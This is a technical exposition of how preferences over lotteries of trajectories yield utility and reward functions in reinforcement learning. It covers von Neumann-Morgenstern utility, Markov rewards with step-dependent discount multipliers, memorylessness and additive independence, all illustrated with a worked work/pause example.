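Denti (2015) proves the result in *Expected Utility*, a set of MIT lecture notes, by comparing every outcome with the best and the worst. Suppose there are finitely many outcomes. Completeness and transitivity let us order them from the worst, $x_*$, to the best, $x^*$. No lottery is better than $x^*$, because we can replace any lottery's outcomes with $x^*$ one at a time. By independence, no replacement makes the lottery worse, and the last one gives $x^*$ for certain. By the same reasoning, no lottery is worse than $x_*$. If $x^*$ and $x_*$ tie, all lotteries tie and we can give every outcome a utility of 0. Otherwise, $x^*$ is strictly better than $x_*$.

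Write $M_p$ for the lottery that gives $x^*$ with probability $p$ and $x_*$ otherwise. These lotteries will serve as a measuring scale, but first we have to show that a larger $p$ is always better. If $p$ is above 0, then $M_p\succ x_*$, because we can think of $x_*$ as a mixture that gives $x_*$ in both cases, and $M_p$ replaces one of the two with something better. Now take a smaller probability $q$. We can write

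$$M_q=\tfrac{q}{p}M_p+\left(1-\tfrac{q}{p}\right)x_*,\qquad M_p=\tfrac{q}{p}M_p+\left(1-\tfrac{q}{p}\right)M_p.$$

The two mixtures differ only in their last part, which is $x_*$ in one and $M_p$ in the other. Since $M_p\succ x_*$, independence gives $M_p\succ M_q$.

By continuity, every outcome $x$ ties with $M_p$ for some $p$. There is only one such $p$, because different values of $p$ give lotteries that don't tie with each other. This probability is the utility of $x$, written $u(x)$. The best outcome has utility 1 and the worst has utility 0.

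It remains to show that expected utility ranks the lotteries correctly. Let $A$ be a lottery that gives outcomes $x_1,\dots,x_n$ with probabilities $a_1,\dots,a_n$. Independence lets us replace each $x_i$ with the lottery $M_{u(x_i)}$, which is exactly as good, without changing how good $A$ is. After all the replacements, only $x^*$ and $x_*$ are left, and adding up the chances of $x^*$ gives

$$A\sim\sum_{i=1}^{n}a_i\,M_{u(x_i)}=M_{\bar u},\qquad \bar u=\sum_{i=1}^{n}a_i\,u(x_i).$$

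So every lottery is exactly as good as the point on the scale given by its expected utility. Since higher points are better, $A\preceq B$ if and only if the expected utility of $A$ is at most that of $B$.

Weaker forms of independence are also enough. Denti reports a 1953 theorem by Israel Herstein and John Milnor whose independence condition requires only that if $A\sim B$, then a fair coin toss between $A$ and $C$ is exactly as good as one between $B$ and $C$. Their version of continuity is stated differently, and the proof is much harder. But anyone testing whether a preference satisfies independence can check only ties and fair coin tosses.

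Researchers have also written the theorem in languages that let a computer check the proof, including Isabelle (Parsert and Kaliszyk, 2026, *Von Neumann Morgenstern Utility Theorem*) and Lean 4 (Li, 2025, *From Axioms to Algorithms*). The check guarantees that the conclusion follows from the conditions as written, but not that these are the intended conditions. For example, Li's printed version of continuity applies to any lotteries $p$, $q$ and $r$ where $p$ is at least as good as $q$, $q$ is at least as good as $r$, and $p$ is strictly better than $r$. It requires some mixture of $p$ and $r$, with positive weight on both, to be strictly better than $q$. If $q$ is $p$ itself, this mixture would have to be strictly better than $p$, which independence rules out. Li's printed conditions can therefore hold together only for someone who is indifferent between all lotteries. The usual version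 avoids this problem by applying only when $p$ is strictly better than $q$ and $q$ is strictly better than $r$.

### The utilities of the W/P example

Suppose someone's preference over the seven histories of up to two steps satisfies the four conditions, and they rank the empty history worst and WW best. For each of the other five histories, we ask them what chance of WW, with the empty history otherwise, would be exactly as good as getting that history for certain. The second column of the table gives their answers. Multiplying these by 3 makes them easier to read and doesn't affect any comparison.

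| History | Chance of WW that makes the gamble exactly as good | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | 0 | 0 |
| P | 1/3 | 1 |
| PP | 3/5 | 1.8 |
| W | 2/3 | 2 |
| WP | 5/6 | 2.5 |
| PW | 13/15 | 2.6 |
| WW | 1 | 3 |

We can use these utilities to predict the person's preferences in comparisons they weren't asked about. For example, a fair coin toss between P and PW has an expected utility of (1 + 2.6)/2 = 1.8, so the person should be indifferent between it and getting PP for certain. If they aren't, either one of their earlier answers was wrong or their preference doesn't satisfy the four conditions. The utilities also rank policies. If a policy produces WW with probability 1/2, and WP and PW with probability 1/4 each, its expected utility is 2.775, so the person should prefer it to getting PW for certain.

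When histories can be of any length, there may be no best or worst one, so the method needs a change, which Denti's notes also cover. We choose two reference outcomes, one strictly better than the other, and give them utilities of 0 and 1. If an outcome $x$ is better than both, we find the probability $\alpha$ for which a lottery that gives $x$ with probability $\alpha$, and the lower reference otherwise, is exactly as good as the upper reference. Then $\alpha\,u(x)=1$, so $u(x)=1/\alpha$. Outcomes worse than both references get negative utilities in a similar way.

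In the W/P example, the empty history and P can serve as the references. A 1/3 chance of WW is as good as P for certain, so WW has a utility of 3. The other histories get the utilities in the last column, so multiplying by 3 amounts to using a single pause as the unit. Adding longer histories later doesn't change any number already in the table. Expected utilities are finite because the lotteries that Bowling and colleagues consider have finitely many possible outcomes.

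### Paying the utility out as reward

A utility applies to a whole history, while an agent receives rewards step by step. If every history has the same length, we can set the reward to zero until the last step and then give the utility of the whole history. The total reward is then $u$, which is all the expected reward criterion requires.

This doesn't work when histories of different lengths are outcomes, because a step may or may not be the last. If we paid the full utility after every step in the W/P example, the history WP would earn 2 for W and then 2.5 for WP, a total of 4.5 instead of 2.5. Bowling and colleagues instead pay each step the change in utility that it brings about. If step $t$ follows history $h$, its reward is

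$$r(t;h)=u(h\cdot t)-u(h).$$

Let $h_i$ be the history after $i$ steps, with $h_0$ the empty history. The rewards along a history of $n$ steps add up to

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(u(h_i)-u(h_{i-1})\bigr)=u(h_n)-u(h_0).$$

Every utility in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. If the empty history has utility 0, the total is $u(h_n)$. The table below shows the resulting rewards for the W/P example.

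| Step | As the first step | After W | After P |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | 2 | 1 | 1.6 |
| P | 1 | 0.5 | 0.8 |

As a check, the rewards in the history PW are 1 for the pause and 1.6 for the work, which sum to 2.6. The reward for working is 2, 1 or 1.6, depending on what came before.

Both methods can split any utility over histories into per-step rewards, and any sum of history-based rewards is itself a utility over histories. Requiring the utility to be a sum of rewards therefore adds nothing to the four conditions. This lets Colaço Carr and colleagues state von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem directly in terms of rewards. For trajectories of a fixed length, a preference satisfies the four conditions if and only if some history-based reward expresses it. Bowling and colleagues say that with rewards of this kind the reward hypothesis holds "trivially", since it requires no assumption beyond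 the four conditions.

The drawback is that the rewards may have no pattern at all. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, point out that the theorem treats each trajectory as entirely independent of the others. In their example, an agent can reach the same state by two routes and then has to choose between two next states. The four conditions allow it to prefer one next state after the first route and the other after the second, in which case it has to remember which route it took.

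### How much of the reward the preference determines

We chose 0 and 1 for the worst and best outcomes, and could have chosen any other two numbers in the same order. Bowling and colleagues prove that this is the only freedom there is. Suppose $u$ and $v$ are both utilities for the same preference. The preference alone determines the chance $c$ at which a gamble on $x^*$ against $x_*$ ties with an outcome $x$. Both utilities must respect that tie, so

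$$u(x)=c\,u(x^*)+(1-c)\,u(x_*),\qquad v(x)=c\,v(x^*)+(1-c)\,v(x_*).$$

Solving the second equation for $c$ and substituting it into the first gives $u(x)=k\,v(x)+d$, where the constants $k>0$ and $d$ are the same for every outcome, so a utility is unique up to its scale and an added constant.

Ratios between utilities are therefore not meaningful. In the W/P example, WW has three times the utility of P, but only twice as much after adding 1 to every utility. Ratios between differences in utility are meaningful because they are the same under every utility function that represents the preference. For example, the gain from the empty history to P always equals the gain from W to WW.

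How far the preference determines the individual rewards depends on which histories count as outcomes. If the person compares only complete trajectories, only the totals matter. We can add 99 to the reward for a first pause and subtract 99 from the reward for whichever step comes next. The total is still 1.8 for PP and 2.6 for PW, even though the reward for the first pause is now 100. We can shift any amount this way at any incomplete history, for example to put the whole utility in the final reward.

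These changes are harmless as long as the run can't end early. But if the agent finds a way to end the run after one step, it will pause, collect its 100 and do so, although the person would rather it worked. The designer could have avoided this by also asking about incomplete runs.

When every incomplete history is also an outcome, the total reward must match the preference after every step. The empty history has no steps, so its total is 0 and we can't add a constant to the totals. The reward for a step is therefore the total after it minus the total before it, and we can choose only the scale. In the W/P example, every reward function that expresses the preference is a positive multiple of the six numbers in the table above.

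### Asking the questions

People find it hard to say that a 2/3 chance of WW is exactly as good as W. It's easier to say which of two options is better, and a binary search needs only answers of this kind. We ask whether the person prefers W or an even chance of WW and the empty history. They prefer W, so the break-even chance is above 1/2. Next we try a 3/4 chance of WW, and they prefer the gamble. Each answer halves the remaining range, so after seven questions we know the break-even chance lies between 85/128 and 86/128 (about 0.664 and 0.672).

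Bowling and colleagues use this idea in an algorithm that sorts the outcomes and then searches for each break-even point. They search for the weight on the worst outcome, so the utility is 1 minus that weight. Sorting $n$ outcomes takes on the order of $n\log n$ comparisons, and the searches take a number proportional to $n$ for a given precision. For the seven W/P histories, a standard sorting method needs at most 14 comparisons, and the searches add 35 more, seven for each of the five histories in the middle.

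The precision needed depends on how close the outcomes are in utility. After four questions each, WP and PW both still have the range 13/16 to 14/16, and the fifth question separates them. If every estimated utility is within $\delta$ of its true value, so is every expected utility. The ranking of two lotteries is then correct whenever their true expected utilities differ by more than $2\delta$.

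Taking differences between measured utilities also stops errors from building up over long runs. If each utility is measured to within $\delta$, each step's reward may be wrong by as much as $2\delta$. When the rewards are summed, the intermediate utilities cancel along with their errors, so the total is wrong by at most $\delta$ if the empty history's utility is exactly 0. If a designer instead estimated twenty step rewards separately, each to within $\delta$, the total could be wrong by $20\delta$.

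### When answers are wrong

The search has no way to correct a wrong answer. Suppose the person answers the first question about W incorrectly and picks the even gamble. The search discards everything above 1/2, so even if all later answers are right, it ends just below 1/2. The utility of W is then about 1.5 instead of 2, which is below PP's 1.8. If the person has already sorted the histories, the designer will notice the contradiction. If nobody notices, the error affects only lotteries that can end after a single W, because the reward for the next step makes up the missing half point.

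Mistakes like this are likely if people are careless. If one answer in ten is wrong, independently of the others, all seven answers are correct less than half the time. Asking each question three times and taking the majority answer raises the chance that all seven are correct to about 82%, but triples the number of questions. Mistakes seem most likely when the two options are almost equally good, which is also when they matter least. If the person answers wrongly at one probability and correctly at the rest, the search ends close to that probability, so the error in the utility is about as large as the gap they misjudged.

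Repeating the questions doesn't correct a consistent bias. Each question in the search compares a guaranteed outcome with a gamble, and Allais's choices suggest that many people give certainty extra weight. Such a person might demand at least an 80% chance of WW before giving up a guaranteed W, and the search would then assign too high a utility to every outcome in the middle of the scale.

One way to check for this is to halve the probabilities on both sides, so that neither outcome is certain. If the person is indifferent between W and a 2/3 chance of WW, then by independence they should also be indifferent between a 1/2 chance of W and a 1/3 chance of WW, where each gamble otherwise gives the empty history. If their answers don't match in this way and they stand by both, no reward function will fit the preference.

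### Why the full table becomes unusable

Even with perfect answers, the method works only for small problems. Runs of twenty W/P steps have 1,048,576 possible trajectories. At seven questions per trajectory and ten seconds per question, the person would be answering for more than two years without a break. Ten possible observations and four actions give forty kinds of step, and runs of only five such steps have over 100 million possible trajectories. In practice, a designer has to assume that the utilities follow some pattern and ask only enough questions to fit it.

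*A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) assumes that the total reward is a weighted sum of a few measurable features of the trajectory. For a self-driving car, these might include the trip's length, its cost and the peak acceleration. To find these features, the designer asks why each objective matters until the answers reach fundamental objectives, then chooses measurable quantities to stand for them. An algorithm picks the cheapest adequate set of quantities. Measuring all the causes of a quantity can replace measuring the quantity itself.

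The weights come from comparisons between pairs of trajectories. Suppose the only features are minutes saved and dollars saved. If a person would rather save ten minutes than five dollars, a minute must be worth at least half a dollar. If they would rather save ten dollars than ten minutes, it is worth at most one dollar. Multiplying both weights by the same positive number changes no comparison, so only their ratio matters, and with two features another binary search can find it.

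With $n$ features, each possible set of weights is a point in $n$-dimensional space. Each answer rules out all the points on one side of a flat boundary through the origin. The method computes a centre of the remaining region and constructs a pair of trajectories whose boundary passes through that centre, so that either answer removes a large part of the region. It needs on the order of $n\log\kappa$ questions, where $\kappa$ is $n$ times the size of the initial region divided by the desired precision. For a fixed set of features, this number doesn't grow with the length of the trajectories, whereas the full table grows exponentially.

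Shi and Knox report no experiments, and the saving depends on strong assumptions. The features must capture everything about the trajectory that the person cares about, and the reward must be linear in them. In the W/P example, counting the two kinds of step isn't enough, because a weight of 2 for each W gives W its correct utility of 2 but gives WW 4 instead of 3. Replacing a quantity with its causes can also make the reward nonlinear. If discomfort rises with the square of acceleration, a reward linear in discomfort is not linear in acceleration.

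The method also assumes that all answers are correct and consistent with each other. Even random answers would never conflict, because every question leaves some weights possible whichever way the person answers. Shi and Knox present this lack of conflict as an advantage. They also count it as a benefit that the method never repeats a question, although repeating questions is a simple way to catch mistakes. A designer could set aside some questions whose answers the fitted weights already imply, and ask those as a test.

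Even if every answer is right, the fitted reward can still misrepresent the person's attitude to risk, because the questions compare only single trajectories, not gambles between them. The two W/P rewards, for example, ranked the four trajectories alike but differed on a coin toss. Similarly, if the person's utilities are the square roots of the weighted sums, an agent trained on the sums may take gambles that the person would turn down. Asking the person for a few break-even probabilities would reveal the difference.

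## Rewards that depend only on the latest step

A latest-step reward replaces the full table with one number for each kind of step. This works in the W/P example if each step also has a discount multiplier that scales all later rewards. W has a reward of 2 and a multiplier of 0.5, and P has a reward of 1 and a multiplier of 0.8. Working therefore earns 2 as the first step, 1 after work and 1.6 after a pause, as in the table, and the reward for pausing scales in the same way.

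Not every preference has this pattern. Bowling and colleagues found a condition, stated only in terms of the preference relation, that holds for exactly those that do.

### How a preference can state the size of a difference

A preference relation tells us which of two lotteries is better, and it may seem unable to tell us that one difference is half as large as another. But it can do so through mixtures. Suppose that $A$ is better than $B$ by $\alpha$ times as much as $C$ is better than $D$. If the preference has a utility $u$, this means

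$$u(A)-u(B)=\alpha\,\bigl(u(C)-u(D)\bigr).$$

Move the negative terms to the other side and divide by $1+\alpha$:

$$\tfrac{1}{1+\alpha}u(A)+\tfrac{\alpha}{1+\alpha}u(D)=\tfrac{1}{1+\alpha}u(B)+\tfrac{\alpha}{1+\alpha}u(C).$$

Each side is now the expected utility of a mixture, so the equation says that two lotteries tie:

$$\tfrac{1}{1+\alpha}A+\tfrac{\alpha}{1+\alpha}D\;\sim\;\tfrac{1}{1+\alpha}B+\tfrac{\alpha}{1+\alpha}C.$$

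For example, we can test whether adding W to a pause is worth 0.8 times as much as adding W to nothing by comparing two lotteries. With $\alpha=0.8$, the weights are 5/9 and 4/9. The first lottery gives PW with probability 5/9 and the empty history otherwise. The second gives P with probability 5/9 and W otherwise. Both have an expected utility of 13/9, so the person in the example is indifferent between them, which means that adding W to a pause is worth 0.8 times as much. If they preferred the first lottery, working after a pause would be worth more than 0.8 times as much as working at the start.

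### Temporal gamma-indifference

As with histories earlier, $t\cdot A$ means the step $t$ followed by $A$. Temporal gamma-indifference requires every step $t$ to have a number $\gamma(t)$ between 0 and 1 such that, for all lotteries $A$ and $B$,

$$\tfrac{1}{1+\gamma(t)}(t\cdot A)+\tfrac{\gamma(t)}{1+\gamma(t)}B\;\sim\;\tfrac{1}{1+\gamma(t)}(t\cdot B)+\tfrac{\gamma(t)}{1+\gamma(t)}A.$$

In words, $t\cdot A$ is better than $t\cdot B$ by $\gamma(t)$ times as much as $A$ is better than $B$. This condition is demanding because the same $\gamma(t)$ has to work for every pair of lotteries. We can often find a number that makes the two mixtures tie for a single pair, but that number may not work for other pairs.

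A fair coin decides whether the person gets $A$ or $B$, and one of the two has the step $t$ in front of it. If the multiplier $\gamma(t)$ is 1, the person doesn't care which one that is, even if $A$ is much better than $B$. If it is below 1, they would rather have $t$ in front of the worse lottery, because the step reduces the importance of whatever comes after it. The multiplier may differ from step to step, although *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) adapts the condition to a single multiplier for all steps.

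### The Markov Reward Theorem

Researchers call a latest-step reward a Markov reward, and Bowling and colleagues call their main result the Markov Reward Theorem. It says that a preference satisfies the four von Neumann-Morgenstern conditions and temporal gamma-indifference if and only if there are a reward $r(t)$ and a multiplier $\gamma(t)$ between 0 and 1 for each step such that the rule

$$u(\varepsilon)=0,\qquad u(t\cdot h)=r(t)+\gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

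defines a utility for the preference. Here $\varepsilon$ is the empty history and $h$ is any history. Applying the rule repeatedly to a history of three steps gives

$$u(t_1t_2t_3)=r(t_1)+\gamma(t_1)\,r(t_2)+\gamma(t_1)\gamma(t_2)\,r(t_3),$$

so each reward counts in proportion to the product of all the earlier multipliers.

To prove that the conditions lead to such rewards, start with the utility $u$ that the four conditions guarantee, and add a constant so that $u(\varepsilon)=0$. Define $r(t)=u(t)$, the utility of the history that consists of $t$ alone. Now apply temporal gamma-indifference with $h$ as $A$ and the empty history as $B$. Since $t\cdot\varepsilon$ is just $t$, the tie means that

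$$\tfrac{1}{1+\gamma(t)}u(t\cdot h)+\tfrac{\gamma(t)}{1+\gamma(t)}u(\varepsilon)=\tfrac{1}{1+\gamma(t)}u(t)+\tfrac{\gamma(t)}{1+\gamma(t)}u(h).$$

Multiplying by $1+\gamma(t)$ and using $u(\varepsilon)=0$ gives $u(t\cdot h)=r(t)+\gamma(t)u(h)$.

In the other direction, suppose that some $r$ and $\gamma$ define a utility through this rule. The four conditions hold because any ranking by expected utility satisfies them. Averaging the rule over the histories in a lottery $A$ gives $u(t\cdot A)=r(t)+\gamma(t)u(A)$, and the same holds for $B$. Therefore

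$$u(t\cdot A)-\gamma(t)u(A)=r(t)=u(t\cdot B)-\gamma(t)u(B).$$

If we move the negative terms to the other side of the equation and divide by $1+\gamma(t)$, the two sides become the expected utilities of the two mixtures in the condition, so the mixtures are equally preferred.

The preference determines the rewards up to a positive scale factor. Unless the person is indifferent between all lotteries, it determines the multipliers completely, because rescaling $u$ doesn't change the ratio between two differences in $u$. As Abel and Ho stress, a reward function has no definite meaning until we choose a rule for combining rewards over time. Here that rule includes the multipliers.

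The theorem also explains the pattern in the table. The history-based reward for a step was the change in utility that it brings about, and under the rule this equals

$$u(h\cdot t)-u(h)=\gamma(h)\,r(t),$$

where $\gamma(h)$ is the product of the multipliers of the steps in $h$. The past therefore affects the reward for a step only through one factor, which is the same for every step that could come next. Someone with such a preference may care less about the future after working than after a pause, but the relative value of the things that might happen next stays the same.

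### Finding the rewards and multipliers

Once we have measured the utilities by the method in the previous section, we can read off the rewards and multipliers:

$$r(t)=u(t),\qquad \gamma(t)=\frac{u(t\cdot h)-u(t)}{u(h)}.$$

Any history $h$ with $u(h) \neq 0$ will do. In the W/P example, $r(W)=2$ and $r(P)=1$. The utility of WW is 3, so $\gamma(W)=(3-2)/2=0.5$. The utility of PP is 1.8, so $\gamma(P)=(1.8-1)/1=0.8$. These calculations use four of the measured utilities and leave WP and PW to test the rule. The rule predicts 2 + 0.5 × 1 = 2.5 for WP and 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.6 for PW, matching the values the person gave.

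Bowling and colleagues give an algorithm that always uses $t$ itself as the history $h$. The formula then becomes

$$\gamma(t)=\frac{u(t\cdot t)}{u(t)}-1.$$

This is the published version. The listing in Bowling and colleagues' preprint has $\gamma(t)=u(t)$ instead, which doesn't follow from the theorem and would give W a multiplier of 2. The published formula divides by $u(t)$, so it doesn't work for a step that is exactly as good as the empty history, but we can then use a different step as $h$.

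The algorithm needs only the utilities of the empty history, each single step, and each step done twice. With forty kinds of step, that makes 81 histories. Sorting them takes at most 440 comparisons, and finding 79 break-even points takes seven questions each, or 553 more. At ten seconds a question, the person would finish in under three hours.

This saving makes the estimates less accurate, because measurement errors no longer cancel and can grow with the length of the run. Suppose we measure the utility of P as 0.95 instead of 1 and measure everything else correctly. Then $\gamma(P)$ comes out as 0.89 instead of 0.8. The true utility of a long series of pauses approaches 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + …, which is 5, but the estimated utility approaches 9. A designer who cares about long runs should therefore measure some longer histories too.

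Longer histories are also a good test of the fifth condition, because it has consequences that the person may not expect. The best history of one, two or three steps consists entirely of work, but among four-step histories, PWWW has a utility of 3.8 and WWWW only 3.75. Starting with W halves the value of the next three steps, while starting with P reduces it by only a fifth. When those three steps are all work, this difference outweighs the higher reward for W. Nobody asked the person about four-step histories, so if they insist that WWWW is better, either one of their earlier answers was slightly inaccurate or their preference doesn't satisfy the condition.

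### A preference that no latest-step reward fits

Suppose the person gives WP a utility of 2.2 instead of 2.5, perhaps because they dislike leaving a job half done, and all their other answers stay the same. The utilities of WW and W still require $\gamma(W)=0.5$. But WP now requires $\gamma(W)=(2.2-2)/1=0.2$, and each step can have only one multiplier. Rescaling the utilities doesn't help because it doesn't change the multipliers. So no latest-step reward can express this preference, whatever the multipliers. A history-based reward can express it, and the only change to the earlier table is that a pause after work earns 0.2 instead of 0.5.

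Lowering the utility of WP from 2.5 to 2.2 leaves the person's ranking of the seven histories unchanged and affects only choices that involve gambles. The person is indifferent between P and a fair coin toss between W and the empty history, since both have an expected utility of 1. If W is added to the start of each history, the choice is between WP, with a utility of 2.2, and a coin toss between WW and W, with an expected utility of 2.5. The person prefers the coin toss, so having just worked has changed how they compare the two continuations. With the original utility of 2.5 for WP, they would still have been indifferent.

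### Memorylessness

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh start from the requirement that this kind of change never happens. Their condition, memorylessness, says that for every step $t$ and all lotteries $A$ and $B$ that can follow it,

$$A\preceq B\iff t\cdot A\preceq t\cdot B.$$

This condition is easier to ask about than temporal gamma-indifference because it doesn't involve multipliers. We only need to ask the person whether what they have just done would change their choice between two continuations.

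They prove that a preference satisfies the four conditions and memorylessness if and only if there are rewards $r(t)$ and positive multipliers $m(t)$ for which

$$u(t\cdot h)=r(t)+m(t)\,u(h)$$

is a utility with $u(\varepsilon)=0$. The proof uses the uniqueness of utilities. Take a utility $u$ for the preference, and for each lottery $A$ let $v(A)=u(t\cdot A)$. By memorylessness, $v$ ranks the lotteries in the same order as $u$. Both are therefore utilities for the same preference, so they can differ only by a positive factor and a constant, and these are $m(t)$ and $r(t)$. Conversely, multiplying all utilities by a positive number and adding a constant never changes their order, so the rule implies memorylessness.

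In this set-up, a step includes the state before and the state after the action, and only trajectories that begin in the later state can follow it. If all of those trajectories rank equal to the empty trajectory, the multiplier has no effect and can be any positive number; otherwise, the preference determines its value.

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh call an MDP with such rewards and multipliers an affine-reward MDP. They show that it has an optimal policy that depends only on the current state, provided that every policy has a well-defined expected utility over an infinite run. If the agent reached its current state by the trajectory $\tau$, the total expected utility of a continuation is $u(\tau)$ plus $m(\tau)$ times the expected utility of the continuation alone, where $m(\tau)$ is the product of the multipliers so far. Since $u(\tau)$ is fixed and $m(\tau)$ is positive, neither affects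 which continuation is best.

It is less clear whether people's preferences should be memoryless. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh argue that if the present state contains everything relevant to predicting the future, it should also contain everything needed to compare futures. But how good a future is depends on the person, who may care about past events that don't affect what happens next. For example, yesterday's dinner may have no effect on what a restaurant serves tonight but still matter to someone who likes variety. *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (Pitis, 2019) makes a similar assumption on the more modest grounds that many learning agents choose their actions from the current state alone. This gives a designer a reason to want memoryless preferences, but it isn't evidence that anyone has them.

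### Comparing trajectories or comparing plans

Pitis derived rewards with step-dependent multipliers before either of the other two papers, but from preferences over prospects, which pair a starting state with a policy to follow from there. His main extra condition, dynamic consistency, requires the agent to rank plans the same way just before and just after taking an action. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) shows that the four conditions and dynamic consistency again make the value of a plan equal to a reward plus a multiplier times the value of what follows.

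He avoids trajectories because they leave out what might have happened. If an agent drives along a cliff edge and doesn't fall, its trajectory contains no accident. A rater must choose whether to judge the result or the risk, and judging the risk requires knowing what the agent would have done if it had slipped. This is a serious problem when people rate recordings of single runs, but it matters less when they compare lotteries, because the lottery for that way of driving also includes the runs in which the agent falls.

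Pitis acknowledges that prospects have a drawback too. People find it hard to compare two prospects that start in different states, since an agent never has to choose between them. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh also consider their approach simpler, because it adds one condition while Pitis adds two conditions and an assumption, and because there are far fewer finite trajectories than pairs of states and policies. Lotteries over trajectories seem the better starting point for asking a real person about their preferences.

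### Multipliers above 1

Bowling and colleagues allow multipliers only from 0 to 1, while memorylessness allows any positive number. A multiplier above 1 means that a step makes everything after it matter more. For instance, someone might feel that the next step matters more the more steps they have already taken.

The altered W/P preference gives an example if the person compares only complete two-step runs. The utilities are then 3 for WW, 2.6 for PW, 2.2 for WP and 1.8 for PP. A reward of 1 for W and 0.6 for P, with a multiplier of 2 for both, gives these totals. No multipliers of 1 or less would work, because the second step makes twice as much difference as the first. The preference had no latest-step reward earlier because single steps were also outcomes. The new rewards don't fit single steps, since they give a single W a utility of 1 instead of 2.

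Pitis also allows multipliers above 1, as long as rewards are still discounted in the long run. He reports that two earlier authors, Meyer in 1976 and Epstein in 1983, reached similar formulas with multipliers of at most 1 because they assumed that utility is bounded. Bounded utility rules out a multiplier of 2, for example, because putting a step with that multiplier in front of two lotteries ten times makes the difference between their utilities 1,024 times as large, and further repetitions take it past any limit. The four conditions don't imply that utility is bounded when histories can have any length. The upper limit in temporal gamma-indifference is therefore a separate assumption, and it excludes some preferences that rewards and multipliers could otherwise express.

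### A multiplier of zero

Bowling and colleagues also claim that, for preferences that satisfy the four conditions, temporal gamma-indifference is equivalent to memorylessness if it allows every multiplier from 0 upwards. The equivalence doesn't hold when a multiplier is 0.

The example can include a third step, Q for quitting, with a reward and multiplier of 0, so that nothing after it counts. The histories Q, QW and QP then all have a utility of 0. Temporal gamma-indifference holds for Q, because with $\gamma(Q)=0$ it requires only that $Q\cdot A\sim Q\cdot B$ for all $A$ and $B$. But memorylessness fails, because QP is at least as good as QW, so memorylessness would require P to be at least as good as W, and the person strictly prefers W. The proof of the equivalence assumes that $\gamma(t)$ is greater than 0, so it covers only positive multipliers. The Markov Reward Theorem is unaffected,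 since its proof never divides by $\gamma(t)$.

This case matters because Bowling and colleagues use a multiplier of 0 to represent the end of an episode, such as a finished game. They count every sequence of steps as a history, even those that continue after the game is over, so they need to make the later steps irrelevant. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh don't need to do this, because in their set-up the environment ends the run.

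Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, fix memorylessness by allowing two kinds of step. A step either preserves every comparison between the lotteries that follow it or makes all those lotteries tie. They call the second kind terminal and prove that a step is terminal exactly when its multiplier is zero. Their theorem doesn't assume continuity, so in general its rewards are lists of numbers in order of priority and its multipliers are matrices. If continuity holds, both reduce to ordinary numbers, and the multiplier is positive or zero.

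For preferences that satisfy the four conditions, the repaired condition can be stated more simply: a step may turn a strict preference into a tie, but it must never reverse a strict preference or break a tie. If $A$ and $B$ tie, then $t\cdot A$ and $t\cdot B$ must tie, so $u(t\cdot A)$ depends only on $u(A)$. Both utilities are linear in mixtures, so the graph of $u(t\cdot A)$ against $u(A)$ is a straight line. The line can't slope downwards, because the step would then reverse preferences. Its slope is the multiplier, which is zero exactly when the step is terminal. This suggests that a designer could first ask whether anything after a given step still matters to the person, and measure a multiplier only if it does.

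### Agent-side and designer-side goals

So far, the reward has depended on the agent's own observations and actions. Bowling and colleagues call such goals subjective, because the agent could work out the reward from what it sees. But the preference usually belongs to a designer, who may see more than the agent does. For example, a cleaning robot's sensors might not distinguish a wet floor from a dry one, while the designer's camera does. Two runs that look identical to the robot can then differ in how good they are, but no function of the robot's history can assign them different values.

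Bowling and colleagues call these goals objective and handle them by treating each of the designer's observations, which may include the agent's actions, as a step. The designer then has preferences over lotteries on sequences of these observations. If those preferences satisfy the five conditions, the same theorem gives a reward and a multiplier for each observation. When the designer sees the full state of the environment and the agent's action, both numbers depend on the state and action, as they do in an ordinary MDP.

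The designer must then decide what to send to the agent. One option is to send the reward and the multiplier separately. Bowling and colleagues prefer to send a single number that already includes the discounting:

$$r_i=\Bigl(\prod_{j=1}^{i-1}\gamma(\bar o_j)\Bigr)\,r(\bar o_i),$$

where $\bar o_i$ is the designer's observation at step $i$. The agent then only has to maximise the expected sum of the numbers it receives, which keeps the usual arrangement between agent and environment.

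In the W/P example, a designer who watches the history PW sends 1 and then 0.8 × 2 = 1.6. For WP, they send 2 and then 0.5. These are the rewards in the original history-based table. W no longer has a fixed reward, so the agent can't predict what it will receive from the latest step alone. The designer only has to remember the product of the multipliers so far and update it after each step, without storing the table or the history.

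A designer can also include a record of the past in the observations. Bowling and colleagues suggest this for an agent that first receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses 0 or 1, where the goal is a high expected total with a penalty for variance. If the penalty is large enough, the agent should choose the other number so that the total is always 1, but it can't do this without remembering what it received. Bowling and colleagues attribute the problem to a violation of temporal gamma-indifference and say that adding to what the designer observes overcomes it.

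They are right about the best policy in this one problem, because a designer who can see both numbers can give a reward of 1 whenever the numbers differ. But the preference as a whole still has no reward function, because penalising variance also violates independence. Suppose the penalty is $\lambda$ times the variance. A certain total of 2 is better than a certain total of 0, so independence requires an even mix of the two to be better than a certain 0. The mix has a mean of 1 and a variance of 1, so its score is $1-\lambda$, which is below 0 whenever $\lambda$ is greater than 1. Extra observations don't help, because variance, like expected safety, depends on the whole lottery.

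## Testing for a plain sum or a constant discount

In the W/P example, working halves the value of what follows and pausing reduces it by a fifth. Most reinforcement learning methods instead add up the rewards without multipliers or apply the same multiplier below 1 to every step, which is a constant discount. Both of these simpler rules exclude some preferences that step-dependent multipliers can express. A few questions about fair coin tosses can show whether a person has such a preference.

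### Additive independence

The classical test comes from the study of options with several attributes, such as the price and size of a house. Peter Fishburn developed it in the 1960s, and Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa later presented it as additive independence. When the attributes are periods of time, preferences pass the test if the ranking of any two lotteries depends only on the probabilities of outcomes within each period, not on how outcomes are correlated across periods.

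Suppose one fair coin decides between WW and PP, and another decides between WP and PW. Both coins give a 1/2 chance of work at each step, so additive independence requires the person to be indifferent between them. But the utilities of WW and PP add up to 3 + 1.8 = 4.8, while those of WP and PW add up to 2.5 + 2.6 = 5.1. The person therefore prefers the second coin, which violates additive independence.

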